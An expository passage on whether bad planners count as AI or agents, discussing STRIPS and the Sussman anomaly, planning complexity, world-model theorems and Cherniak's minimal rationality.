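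Another reply is that the intelligence in the case belongs to the programmers. Block agreed with that too, but the reply shows that the verdict depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system includes both the program that computed the noughts-and-crosses table and the program that reads it, then it did formulate its moves, only earlier. Similarly, someone who plans a route at home and then follows a written list of turns has formulated the journey, although a driver who borrows the list has not. The criterion needs a rule about whose past work counts, which its wording does not supply.

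### Competent systems without plans

In the 1980s some AI researchers deliberately stopped building planners, but they did not replace them with giant lookup tables. Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi (1987) played Pengo, an arcade game in which a penguin in a maze of ice blocks avoids deadly bees and can crush them by kicking blocks at them. Pengi did not draw up plans or keep a symbolic map of the maze. It picked out what mattered at the moment, such as the bee chasing it or the block it could kick next, and a network of simple circuits turned this into a move. Some circuits produced candidate moves and others overrode them. To an observer, Pengi could seem to get behind a block in order to use it as a weapon.

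Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built similar robots. One, Herbert, wandered through offices and collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes how its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The arm then pulled back, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the robot would carry on as if it had found the can itself. The dung beetle, by contrast, mistakenly mimes plugging its nest without the ball of dung because its next step does not depend on what is there.

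Pengi and Herbert both meet the loosest reading of "formulate", and Pengi's choice among proposed actions may go slightly beyond it. Neither system puts together a future course of action, so a criterion that requires one would exclude both from AI, even though they came out of a leading AI laboratory. Someone could accept that, but it is a real drawback of the stricter readings, and it has nothing to do with bad planning.

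### What a capable enough agent must contain

Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reply in *General agents contain world models* with a proof that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain a model of its environment, even if nobody built one in.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that action a turns state s into state s′ never changes. A goal is a sequence of one or more steps, each of which is a state to reach or an action to take. The number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also allow a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the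 fault.

Richens and colleagues then define a bounded agent by two numbers, a failure rate δ (delta) and a maximum depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best probability that any agent could achieve

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. The definition doesn't specify how it must do this.

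The theorem says that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's probabilities from its choices. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that does only half as well as the best possible one (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.01 if it can handle depth 10,001. At depth 2 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can be off by more than 1.

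The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. The agent has to return to the door and push it ten times, betting that it will open either at most r times or more than r times. Richens and colleagues set up the goals so that the agent's actions reveal which outcome it is pursuing. When r is 6, the better bet is "more than 6", which wins about 65% of the time. When r is 7, the better bet is "at most 7", which wins about 62% of the time. A perfect agent switches bets at 7, so an observer can infer that the door opens roughly seven times in ten without ever seeing anyone push it. A less competent agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment.

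In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked even on agents that broke the assumptions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model's average error still shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The theorem does not apply to a thermostat, which has one goal and no sequence of steps to complete. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results need not contain a world model, because it needs only the action most likely to produce each result. Pengi and Herbert each had a narrow job and could perceive only part of their surroundings, while the theorem's proof covers only fully observed environments. They are therefore not counterexamples, and the theorem does not show that they had hidden models.

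The result also does not show that capable agents plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a model is encoded in the agent's policy (the rule that gives its action in each situation), not that the agent uses it. A lookup table that listed a good action for every history and every goal up to depth 101 would satisfy the definition of a bounded agent, and an observer could extract an accurate world model from it by the method of bets. But the program reading the table would only look up entries, so "world model" has a looser meaning here than an internal representation that the system consults to predict what its actions will lead to.

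The conclusion still holds for an agent that fails most of the time, provided it can handle deep enough goals. But the argument does require a minimum of quality, because δ must be below 1. Below that minimum, there is no guarantee in either direction. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a good world model and still perform terribly because it makes errors in planning. Their method might then miss the model, while examining the agent's internal workings might reveal it. The criterion is supposed to include such bad planners, but a test based on competence could overlook them.

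### A proposed minimum for the word "agent"

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, would make planning part of the definition of an agent, which is much stricter than Poole and Mackworth's usage. Bent sets three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through "multi-step planning and execution, not just optimization" and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep an up-to-date representation of its environment's state across interactions. Systems that meet all three can rank as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five scales, including autonomy and the complexity of their goals.

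A simple thermostat and the noughts-and-crosses table both fail because they only react. The searching program is a harder case. It looks several moves ahead, but if it starts afresh from the board every turn, it seems to fail the requirement to keep track of its environment.

Bent's examples of systems that just qualify suggest that the required planning is modest. One is an inventory system that reorganises part of a warehouse when stock levels change. Another is an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, which counts because it has "simple multi-step strategies like navigation and recharging". Many robot vacuums do little more than follow rules like those Brooks built into his robots. Bent does not say how to tell a multi-step strategy from a series of reactions, which is a serious gap in a definition that excludes purely reactive systems.

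The three requirements don't include planning well. A robot vacuum cleaner that took a needlessly long route round the flat would still be an agent. The requirement of a lasting effect would exclude a robot that planned all day and never moved, but not one that spread the dirt around, because the effect doesn't have to achieve the robot's goal.

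## A block-stacking planner that plans badly

Unlike the thermostat and the lookup table, which reach goals without composing plans, STRIPS composes plans by steps that anyone can check on paper, and some of those plans are poor. Fikes and Nilsson wrote the program in the early 1970s at the Stanford Research Institute for a robot that had to find its way between rooms and rearrange objects (*STRIPS*, 1971).

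### States, actions and goals

STRIPS works from a list of statements that are currently true (the world model), a statement that should become true (the goal), and descriptions of the available actions (the operators). Fikes and Nilsson wrote the statements in formal logic and used a theorem-proving program to check what followed from them. Later textbook versions often use plain lists of facts, which are enough for stacking blocks.

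An operator has three parts. The precondition lists what must be true before the action is possible, the delete list names the facts that the action makes false, and the add list names the facts that it makes true. Two operators will do for the example below, where "clear" means that a block has nothing on top of it:

- Stack x on y. Precondition: x is on the table, x is clear, y is clear. Delete: x is on the table, y is clear. Add: x is on y.
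- Put x on the table. Precondition: x is on y, x is clear. Delete: x is on y. Add: x is on the table, y is clear.

To predict an action's result, the program takes the current list of facts, removes those on the delete list and adds those on the add list. These changes happen only in the model. Fikes and Nilsson distinguish an operator from the routine that actually moves the robot. In one of their test problems, STRIPS planned for the robot to climb on a box and turn on a light, although the real robot could do neither.

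The program works on one subgoal at a time, searching largely backwards from the goal. It first checks whether the goal is already true in the model. If it isn't, the program looks for an operator whose add list would supply something missing, and puts that operator's precondition at the front of its list of subgoals. Once the precondition is true, the program applies the operator to the model and moves to the next item on the list.

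### The Sussman anomaly

A planner that works on one subgoal at a time has trouble with a small problem named after Gerald Sussman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The two subgoals are to put A on B and B on C, and only one block can move at a time.

```
  Start            Goal

                    A
  C                 B
  A   B             C
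 -------          -----
```

Suppose a planner of the STRIPS type takes "A on B" first. The operator that supplies this fact is "stack A on B", which requires A to be clear. C is in the way, so clearing A becomes a subgoal, and putting C on the table achieves it. The whole plan comes out like this:

| Move | What it is for | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. C to the table | Clears A | All three blocks on the table |
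| 2. A onto B | Achieves "A on B" | A on B, C on the table |
| 3. A to the table | Clears B | All three blocks on the table |
| 4. B onto C | Achieves "B on C" | B on C, A on the table |
| 5. A onto B | Restores "A on B" | A on B on C |

Taking "B on C" first is worse. B can go onto C at once, but this buries A under two blocks.

| Move | What it is for | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B onto C | Achieves "B on C" | B on C on A |
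| 2. B to the table | Clears C | C on A, B on the table |
| 3. C to the table | Clears A | All three blocks on the table |
| 4. A onto B | Achieves "A on B" | A on B, C on the table |
| 5. A to the table | Clears B | All three blocks on the table |
| 6. B onto C | Restores "B on C" | B on C, A on the table |
| 7. A onto B | Restores "A on B" | A on B on C |

The optimal plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. No plan can be shorter, because all three blocks have to move. A and B start on the table and must end up on other blocks, and C is on top of A, so it must move before A can.

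The number of moves, seven here, depends on how often the planner rechecks its finished subgoals. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, gives a plan that also starts by putting B on C but takes only five moves. It puts B back on C as soon as A is clear, before moving A. Each of these longer plans contains the optimal plan's three moves in the right order, plus some useless ones. Deleting moves 2 and 3 from the first table leaves only those three. *Blocks World*, a set of lecture notes from Cardiff University, reaches the short plan this way, by deleting steps that cancel each other.

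### Where the fault lies

At every line of both tables, the program has the goal stored as two facts and can check which of them is still missing. It assembles the sequence of moves itself from general operators and correctly predicts the result of each move. If the goal were "C on B", it would produce a different plan. So the program meets the third reading of "formulate", on which a system composes courses of action and compares their predicted results. It also meets the fourth if a robot then carries out the plan because the program found that the plan reaches the goal.

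The fault is in the search. In the optimal plan, the first and last moves serve "A on B" and the middle one serves "B on C". A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other never generates this sequence, so it cannot select it.

The same thing had already happened in Fikes and Nilsson's tests. For the light-switch problem, STRIPS ran for 113 seconds and returned six steps: go to the box, climb on it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb on it, turn on the light. Climbing on and off the box before pushing it achieves nothing. Presumably the program worked on "the robot is on the box" before "the box is next to the switch" and then had to undo it. Fikes and Nilsson called the plan "interesting but non-optimal" and attributed it to a search that tends to follow one line of moves to the end before trying others.

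A cruder method does better on the anomaly. A program could put every block on the table and then build the tower from the bottom, without searching for a short plan. Here it would move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B, which is optimal. The quality of a plan is therefore weak evidence of how much deliberation went into it.

Nau's comment on the anomaly closely fits the criterion. He notes that the five-move plan does achieve the goal, and that the problem "would be of no concern" if nobody cared how good a plan was. He adds that planning researchers had until recently said little about wanting good plans, although that aim seemed to motivate many of their methods. They had practical reasons for it. If a machine-shop planner orders the drilling of holes arbitrarily, the shop may need repeated tool changes, whereas a better planner would group holes of the same size. Wanting a better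 planner for such reasons presupposes that the clumsy one is a planner too.

### A planner that may not undo its work

Some planners are designed not to undo a subgoal once they have achieved it. Sussman's program HACKER, the subject of his thesis *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), wrote small block-stacking programs and corrected their mistakes. Sussman (1973) explained in *Progress Report* that HACKER "protected" each finished subgoal, so any later move that would undo it caused an error.

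In his example, all three blocks start on the table and the goal is the same tower. HACKER's first program puts A on B, protects that arrangement, and then cannot clear B to put it on C. HACKER traces the error to the order of the subgoals and solves the problem by rewriting the program to put B on C first.

Changing the order of the subgoals does not help with the anomaly itself. If A goes onto B first, B cannot move. If B goes onto C first, A is at the bottom of a stack of three, and B has to come off C again before A can move. A planner that always protects finished subgoals and can only reorder the two therefore finds no plan. Teachers describe the anomaly differently, probably because some planners can undo a finished subgoal and others cannot. Dyer writes in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that a planner that does not interleave its subgoals cannot solve the problem, which fits planners that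 cannot undo a finished subgoal. Slides from the University of Edinburgh say that STRIPS produced inefficient plans, which fits planners that can undo finished subgoals.

On this problem, the planner that gives up formulated parts of plans but not a plan. It represented the goal, composed the beginnings of two plans, predicted where they led, and dropped both because of those predictions. That meets much of the third reading, but formulating something means ending up with it. A committee that discusses many drafts without agreeing on any of them has not formulated a policy.

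The criterion is about systems, though, and it would be strange if a program stopped being AI whenever someone gave it a problem it couldn't solve. The same planner can build the tower when all the blocks start on the table. It seems enough that it produces plans for some problems. The criterion's wording doesn't mention this requirement of competence, which is very low, since a planner could meet it with bad plans for easy problems.

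Returning no plan can also be the right answer. If the goal is to have block A on B and B on A, no plan can achieve it, so a planner that reports failure is working correctly.

### Four standards for planners

Planning researchers have separate words for the different things that a planner might guarantee:

- A sound planner returns only valid plans.
- A complete planner returns a valid plan whenever one exists.
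- An optimal planner returns only optimal plans.
- A satisficing planner settles for a valid plan that is good enough, and often for the first one it finds, without any guarantee about its cost.

A plan doesn't have to reach the goal to be called a plan. The University of Edinburgh's *State-Space Search and the STRIPS Planner* defines a plan as any sequence of actions, including an empty one, and calls it a "solution" only if it reaches the goal.

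The simple block-stacking planner is sound, because it checks the goal against the predicted state before returning a plan. It isn't optimal, as the anomaly shows, and it isn't complete either. The Edinburgh slides mention the problem of exchanging the values of two variables. Suppose that x holds 1, y holds 2, a third variable is spare, and the only action is to copy one variable into another. The solution is to copy x into the spare variable, then y into x, then the spare into y. A planner that works on "x holds 2" first copies y into x, which erases the 1. Starting with "y holds 1" erases the 2 instead. With blocks, a bad start only adds a few moves, because every move can be reversed. Copying can't be reversed, so a planner that finishes one subgoal first can't find the solution.

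A simple planner can be sound, complete and optimal. It examines every plan of one move, then every plan of two moves, and so on, and returns the first that works, which is optimal if every move counts equally. Fikes and Nilsson considered a search of this kind and rejected it as impractical because it would generate too many world models. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, but ten have about 59 million and fifteen have about 66 trillion. A* search, a standard improvement, ranks unfinished plans by the number of moves so far plus an estimate of the moves still needed, and it still guarantees an optimal plan if the estimate is never too high. In the worst case, however, the memory it needs grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

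### Why planning is hard

Cleverer programming is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a problem has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete in the STRIPS format with plain facts instead of general formulas.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in the class, meaning that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for all the others. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

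Course slides from the University of Basel explain the proof. It starts with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and limits the length of the tape. A set of facts describes the machine's internal state, the position of its reading head and the symbol in each cell of the tape. Each rule of the machine becomes a group of operators, whose preconditions describe the situation before a step and whose effects describe the situation after it. The goal is for the machine to reach the state that means "yes". A valid plan exists exactly when the machine reaches that state, so a planner that could quickly solve every planning problem could also quickly solve any problem that such a machine can solve.

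Planning remains hard even with simple operators. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that Bylander's result holds even if no operator has more than two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, planning is still NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Its exact difficulty is unknown. The shortest valid plan may also be enormous. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one, takes more than a billion moves with thirty discs.

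These results describe the worst case, and many planning problems are much easier. According to the Basel slides, deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost is in the same complexity class as deciding whether any plan exists in the general case. In simpler settings, the two problems differ in difficulty. Nau reports that if actions never make anything false and never require anything to be false, a planner can quickly determine whether a plan exists by handling each subgoal separately. Determining whether there is a plan below a given length is still NP-complete, because a short plan has to use single actions for several subgoals at once. He gives the example of John, who lives two miles from a bakery and two miles from a dairy, with one mile between the shops. If John plans for the bread and the milk separately and returns home in between, he travels eight miles, compared with five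 for a combined trip.

Blocks are another such setting. Putting everything on the table and building from the bottom always works, and no block moves more than twice. Finding an optimal plan is NP-hard, as Nau proved with Naresh Gupta, and the surprise is that the Sussman anomaly has nothing to do with it. The hardness comes from what they call deadlocks, as in this example of Nau's:

```
  Start             Goal

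  A                 A
  B   D             E   D
  C   E             B   C
 -------           -------
```

D has to go onto C, which is underneath A, and A has to go onto E, which is underneath D. Moving either A or D to the table would break this deadlock. A is the better choice because it has to come off B anyway so that E can go between them. The resulting plan takes five moves (A and B to the table, D onto C, E onto B, A onto E), while a plan that moves D to the table first takes at least six. When many deadlocks overlap, nobody knows a fast way to choose which blocks to set aside.

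### Optimal plans, or only valid ones?

If a system had to find optimal plans to count as AI, STRIPS would not qualify, because it found a suboptimal plan for its inventors' own test problem. Satisficing planners that ever returned a plan with a wasted step would not qualify either, and planners that guarantee optimality would fall short whenever a problem was too large for them to finish. Few practical planners would be left. The standard would also rule out people, because their powers of inference are limited too.

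A demand for valid plans is much weaker, and it can mean either completeness or soundness. If it means completeness, Bylander's result applies, and no planner is likely to meet the demand in reasonable time on every problem. If it means soundness, the demand is easy to meet, because checking a plan takes only one pass through its steps. Even a program that always answers "no plan" is sound, so soundness alone can't identify planners.

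Part of the demand for soundness does follow from the idea of formulating, because a system that ignores its own predictions is not really comparing plans. But a plan can pass the planner's own check and still be invalid. Suppose the programmer leaves "y is clear" off the delete list of "stack x on y". For the anomaly, the planner can now propose moving C to the table, then A onto B, then B onto C. Its list still describes B as clear after A is placed on it, so the planner predicts that the third move will complete the tower. The plan is as short as the optimal one, but a real robot arm that can lift only one block would get stuck at the third move.

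The program represents its goal, composes actions and predicts their effects exactly as before. If AI had to produce valid plans, one missing entry would stop the program from counting as AI until someone corrected it. Someone who wants the requirement could reply that a single mistake shouldn't count, and that a system must produce valid plans often enough. That is reasonable, but they would then have to say how often, on which problems, and why the threshold belongs there. This matters in practice for language models, which can write a plan for stacking blocks without running any check of this kind.

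Fikes and Nilsson suggested a different standard in reply to some colleagues who doubted the value of chaining operators together automatically when a programmer could write the longer procedures by hand. They argued that any stock of ready-made procedures is finite, and that a "truly 'intelligent' system" should always be able to solve problems slightly harder than those it has solved before. This standard measures competence by the range of problems a system can solve, not by the quality of its plans, so a planner could meet it even if every plan it made included a wasted step.

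## How irrational an agent can be: Cherniak's minimal rationality

The planner that struggles with the Sussman anomaly has facts and operators that together imply that three moves will build the tower, but it does not draw that conclusion. Philosophers of mind have asked how far such failures can go before it no longer makes sense to say that a creature has beliefs and goals. They use "agent" more strictly than Russell and Norvig do, to mean a creature whose beliefs and desires explain what it does.

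In the early 1980s, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a strict principle of rationality, under which an agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. He also used the principle to define knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. On this definition, it makes little sense to say that something has knowledge but never uses it.

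The principle doesn't require good plans. Newell counted any action that leads to the goal as acceptable, and an agent has reason to prefer the easier of two such actions only if saving effort is another of its goals. An agent without that goal could use the seven-move plan for the anomaly. The principle is still demanding, because Newell credited an agent with knowing everything that follows from the statements it holds. In this sense, the planner that protects its finished subgoals and gives up "knows" that the three moves would work, yet it selects none of them.

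Newell was aware of such counterexamples and called his principle an approximation. It is good for predicting that people can find their way to their own bedrooms, but poor for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. Where it fails, an observer has to examine the agent's internal processing. So the planner may still have knowledge and goals, even though they do not explain this part of its behaviour.

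### Why ascribing beliefs seems to require rationality

An observer sees what a creature does, not what it believes or wants. A woman who opens an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe it is raining, or want to get wet and believe umbrellas attract water. Either explanation assumes that her action makes sense given her beliefs and desires. Without that assumption, any beliefs and desires would fit any action.

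*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) quotes Donald Davidson's claim that anyone who attributes beliefs is committed to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in a person's behaviour, beliefs and desires. Davidson doubted that anyone could clearly say what should convince us that a man prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, all at the same time. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will want to exchange whichever drink he gets, so it is hard to say what he wants.

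Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion from his intentional stance. An observer can predict a chess program's moves from its circuits (the physical stance), from how its programmers designed it to work (the design stance), or by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a suitable move (the intentional stance). The intentional stance works only while the program behaves fairly sensibly. Dennett wrote that when we find apparent irrationality, "our grounds for ascribing any beliefs at all" weaken.

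Cherniak objects that both philosophers start by requiring much rationality and end up requiring perfect rationality. In his general statement, Davidson requires "a large degree" of consistency, but in his example he assumes that preferences never form a circle. Cherniak thinks this is false of people, because inconsistent preferences often best explain what they say and do. People are inconsistent partly because they recall different beliefs in different situations and so never compare them. Cherniak also argues that if only a perfectly rational creature could have beliefs, nobody would have any, and talk of beliefs would be at most a useful fiction.

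### "Some, but not necessarily all"

Cherniak starts from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden in a room. He has Watson throw in a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and watches her run to the hiding place. Anyone can predict this from her desire to keep the photograph and her belief that fire would destroy it, without assuming that she is perfectly rational.

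Cherniak therefore proposes a weaker condition. An agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires must attempt "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that are apparently appropriate. An action is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. Meeting this condition is necessary for having beliefs and desires, but Cherniak does not claim that it is sufficient.

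The word "apparently" in Cherniak's condition means that an agent can plan rationally from false beliefs. If we treat a world model as a set of beliefs, the vacuum-cleaning robot with the wrong model acts appropriately, given its beliefs, when it sucks only in B and never cleans A. A robot that moved and sucked at random would eventually clean both squares, so an agent can satisfy Cherniak's condition and still do worse at reaching its goal than one that acts at random.

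The condition does not require much planning either. Cherniak allows unconscious inferences, and he counts a young child's action as an inference if the child's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. His condition is closest to the second reading of "formulate", in which a system selects an action by reference to a represented goal, but it also requires that the goal and beliefs cause the action. The agent need not compose and rank alternatives. An agent cannot reason about every choice, because it would then have to reason about which inference to make next, about how to decide that, and so on forever. Cherniak concludes that mechanisms that involve no reasoning must often make the selection.

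### The case against perfection

Cherniak rejects an ideal of rationality on which an agent would undertake *all* the apparently appropriate actions. Such an agent would have to make every inference that its beliefs and desires make useful. His first objection is that nobody applies this standard in practice. Many mathematicians have wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of number theory. They have not found out, but nobody concludes from this that they do not believe the axioms.

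No finite creature could meet the standard. People have limited time and mental capacity, which Cherniak calls the finitary predicament. Even a creature that had the resources of the whole galaxy until the end of the universe would face the same limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* applies the point to every known cognitive agent.

In his 1986 book, which has the same title as the paper, Cherniak illustrated the predicament with a calculation. One can check whether a set of beliefs is consistent by writing out a truth table, which has a line for each combination of true and false. Each additional independent proposition doubles the number of lines. Twenty propositions give about a million lines, and 138 give 2¹³⁸, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak claimed that 138 propositions would be too many for a computer that checked each line in the time light takes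 to cross a proton, even if it had been running since the Big Bang, which he put at twenty billion years ago.

The figures are correct. Light crosses a proton in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the table would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or 62 billion years. The universe is currently estimated to be 13.8 billion years old, so even 136 propositions would be too many to check in that time, and people have far more beliefs than that.

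The calculation shows only that truth tables, the crudest method, are hopeless. Programs that exploit the structure of a problem can often check much larger sets of beliefs, just as many planning problems are easier than the worst case. But nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and a perfectly consistent believer would need one unless it was very cautious about what it believed.

Cherniak denies that perfect rationality is a harmless simplification, like the perfectly elastic particles in the physics of gases. Real gases come close to ideal ones, he argues, but people's chances of finding the best action may be no better than a guess when that requires a very hard deduction. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, distinguishes idealisations that simplify only by degree, and can be reversed, from those that cannot. If perfect rationality is reversible, gradually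 adding forgetfulness and haste to the ideal agent could make it resemble a person. Cherniak's argument suggests that this will not work in general, because an agent that has to choose which inferences to make faces a problem that the ideal agent does not have.

Finally, trying to be perfect would be irrational. A person who deduced everything useful from her beliefs before crossing a road would never get across. Cherniak therefore distinguishes what an agent *ought* to infer from what it *must* infer to have beliefs at all. His standards can be arranged from the most demanding to the least:

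- Deductive closure: the agent draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, including the useless ones.
- Ideal rationality: it draws every conclusion that seems useful.
- Pragmatic rationality: it draws every conclusion that seems useful and that it could feasibly reach.
- Minimal rationality: it draws some of these.
- No standard: it need not draw any.

Someone can fall short of pragmatic rationality and still be rational enough, by the minimal standard, to count as an agent. If she misses an obvious inference, she has reasoned worse than she should have, but she still has the beliefs from which she could have drawn it.

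### The case for a minimum

Cherniak also rejects the view that rationality is unnecessary. On the simplest theory of this kind, people believe whatever they would affirm. Suppose a man below a dam doesn't want to drown. He agrees that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. According to this theory, he has both beliefs even if he never concludes that the dam will break and never thinks of leaving. An observer who knew what he would affirm could predict what he would say, but almost nothing else he would do.

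Making some valid inferences also isn't enough for an agent to have beliefs. Cherniak imagines an agent that starts from a proposition p and deduces "p and p", then "p and p, and p", and so on. Each step is logically correct but useless to the agent, so Cherniak denies that it has beliefs.

He then adds a requirement, which he calls negative rationality, that an agent must also refrain from enough of the *inappropriate* actions. Otherwise random behaviour would qualify. A robot arm that moved at random among three blocks would eventually put A on B, and also B on A. Given enough time, it would do something appropriate to almost any goal, so nobody would have a reason to ascribe one goal to it instead of another.

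So Cherniak's "some" does set a minimum standard of quality. The agent must be more likely to do what makes sense given its own beliefs than it would be by chance. An agent with false beliefs can meet this standard and still fail every time, so the standard doesn't require a minimum rate of success.

The philosopher Stephen Stich praised Cherniak's book and agreed that most philosophers had set the requirement for rationality too high. But he was "a bit skeptical" of the claim that beliefs and desires are useless for prediction without a minimum of rationality. He did not pursue this doubt, but one possible reason for it is that mistakes can be regular enough to predict. Suppose a man always infers from wet streets that it has rained, forgetting that the council washes them. An observer who knows this habit can predict that he will take an umbrella on mornings when the council has washed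 the streets.

The man in this example is still minimally rational, because he takes an umbrella when he believes that it is raining. A man without even that minimum would consistently act against his own desires. He would want to stay dry, believe that it is raining, and leave his umbrella at home for that reason. His behaviour would be easy to predict, but an observer could explain it equally well by supposing that he wants to get wet. Researchers who try to infer goals mathematically face the same ambiguity. Evidence about the man's brain might favour the stranger explanation, that he wants to stay dry. Stich's doubt therefore has some force against an argument that rests only on prediction, though it's hard to see how anyone could ascribe such beliefs and desires from behaviour alone.

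### How much is "some"?

Dennett had anticipated a proposal like Cherniak's and asked what would guide the choice of a standard below perfection. He wondered why one particular set of inferences should be required, whether of a given person, all earthlings or ten-year-old girls. The objection is serious, because requiring "some" inferences could mean requiring one or nearly all of them.

Cherniak accepts that his condition is vague, but he denies that every useful concept has a sharp definition like that of "prime number". For example, we can usefully warn a visitor that an antique chair is fragile without knowing exactly what weight would break it. On his view, having beliefs depends on a cluster of inferences. An agent can lack any one of them, with the possible exception of a few obvious ones, but it cannot lack them all.

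He also thinks psychology can make the condition more precise. Some inferences are harder for people than others, and failing at an easy one counts more against having the belief. Most people can get from "if it rains, the match is off" to "if the match is on, it isn't raining", so an observer can expect them to do it. Failing to settle Goldbach's conjecture doesn't count against anyone. Memory matters too. If a man is thinking that his landlord gets angry whenever he plays the trumpet, and also that he is playing it now, he should conclude that the landlord will be angry. Missing that conclusion is a smaller failure if the first belief is in his memory but he isn't thinking of it.

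This answers part of Dennett's question, since it gives a reason to expect more in one case than in another. But it makes the standard depend on the creature's own abilities, which could lower the standard too far. If an animal never combines two beliefs, one could excuse every failure by saying that combining beliefs is too hard for its kind. Cherniak's requirement that an agent make *some* useful inferences stops the standard from falling to zero, but leaves open how low it can fall.

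Simon Evnine's *The Universality of Logic* would set a firmer limit. It argues that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities, so a psychological theory cannot be correct about a rational creature if it implies that those abilities are too hard for it. Cherniak's paper left open whether there are any inferences that every rational creature must be able to make. The obvious candidate is modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", which the man below the dam fails to make.

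A similar requirement for planning might be that an agent can recognise when an available action would achieve its goal and, at least sometimes, choose it for that reason. Both of the block-stacking planners can do this, even the one that gives up on the Sussman anomaly. The requirement concerns whether a system can do this at all and sets no minimum score, so it suits a criterion that accepts bad plans. Some cases remain borderline, such as a system that recognises such an action once in a thousand attempts.

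### The argument from error

A different argument is that planning well is possible only if planning badly is possible too. In *The Error Condition* (2019), Fix compares traffic laws with the law of gravity. If fruit fell faster than a supposed law of gravity allowed, the law would be false, but someone who drives on the left in America breaks the traffic law without making it false. A standard for action is like a traffic law in that it applies to conduct that can violate it.

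The principle "Agents take the means that they know will achieve their goals" can be used to predict behaviour or to judge it. Newell uses it to predict, so when an agent does something else, the prediction has failed. If the principle is instead a standard, the agent has made a mistake. Cherniak separates the two uses in a similar way when he distinguishes minimal from pragmatic rationality.

Christine Korsgaard holds that a rational being must be able to "disobey, resist, or fail to follow" any principle that commands it. Douglas Lavin examined her view in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004). According to Fix, Lavin reads her as saying that each agent must itself be able to go wrong, but accepts only the weaker claim that some kind of action must be such that the agent would break the principle by doing it. The weaker claim allows for an agent so good that it never errs.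 A flawless planner would still be subject to the standard "choose means that achieve the goal", because some plans would violate it.

The weaker claim is enough to settle whether bad planners can count. If planning has a standard, a planner could fall short of it. That planner would still be planning, because otherwise its poor plan would be no more a mistake than a stone's failure to plan.

Korsgaard's own theory makes this harder to maintain, because she derives the standards of action from what action is. Lindeman describes a prominent objection to such theories. If a thing's standards come from the kind of thing it is, a thing that violates them seems not to belong to that kind. For example, if planning just is choosing effective means, an ineffective plan would not be a plan. Korsgaard answers with the example of a house. A badly built house is still a house, and it is bad *as* a house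 because it shelters people poorly, but a heap of bricks with no walls or roof is not a house.

### Can planning be bad without limit?

The argument from error shows that some bad planning is possible, but it doesn't show that planning can be bad without limit. The house comparison already implies a limit, and that limit depends on more than structure. If a net is stretched across four posts, whether it counts as a roof depends partly on whether it could keep anything out.

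Fix's account of error gives a more general reason. If the ability to act consisted partly in an ability to follow principles and partly in an ability to break them, the standard for acting would be "follow the principle and break it", which nobody can meet. If the two were separate abilities, the standard would be "follow it or break it", which anyone would meet no matter what they did. Neither can serve as a standard, so Fix concludes that breaking a principle is a way that exercising the ability to follow it can go wrong, rather than an activity on a par with following it.

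An agent must have some ability to plan in order to plan badly, just as an animal must be able to walk in order to trip. Fix quotes Gilbert Ryle, who wrote that a person who can calculate must also be able to miscalculate, but that miscalculating is "not another competence but a liability". An undeveloped ability is enough, since a child who can add only small numbers is still adding when she gets a large sum wrong. But a creature that could not get any sum right under any conditions would not be miscalculating when it wrote down a number.

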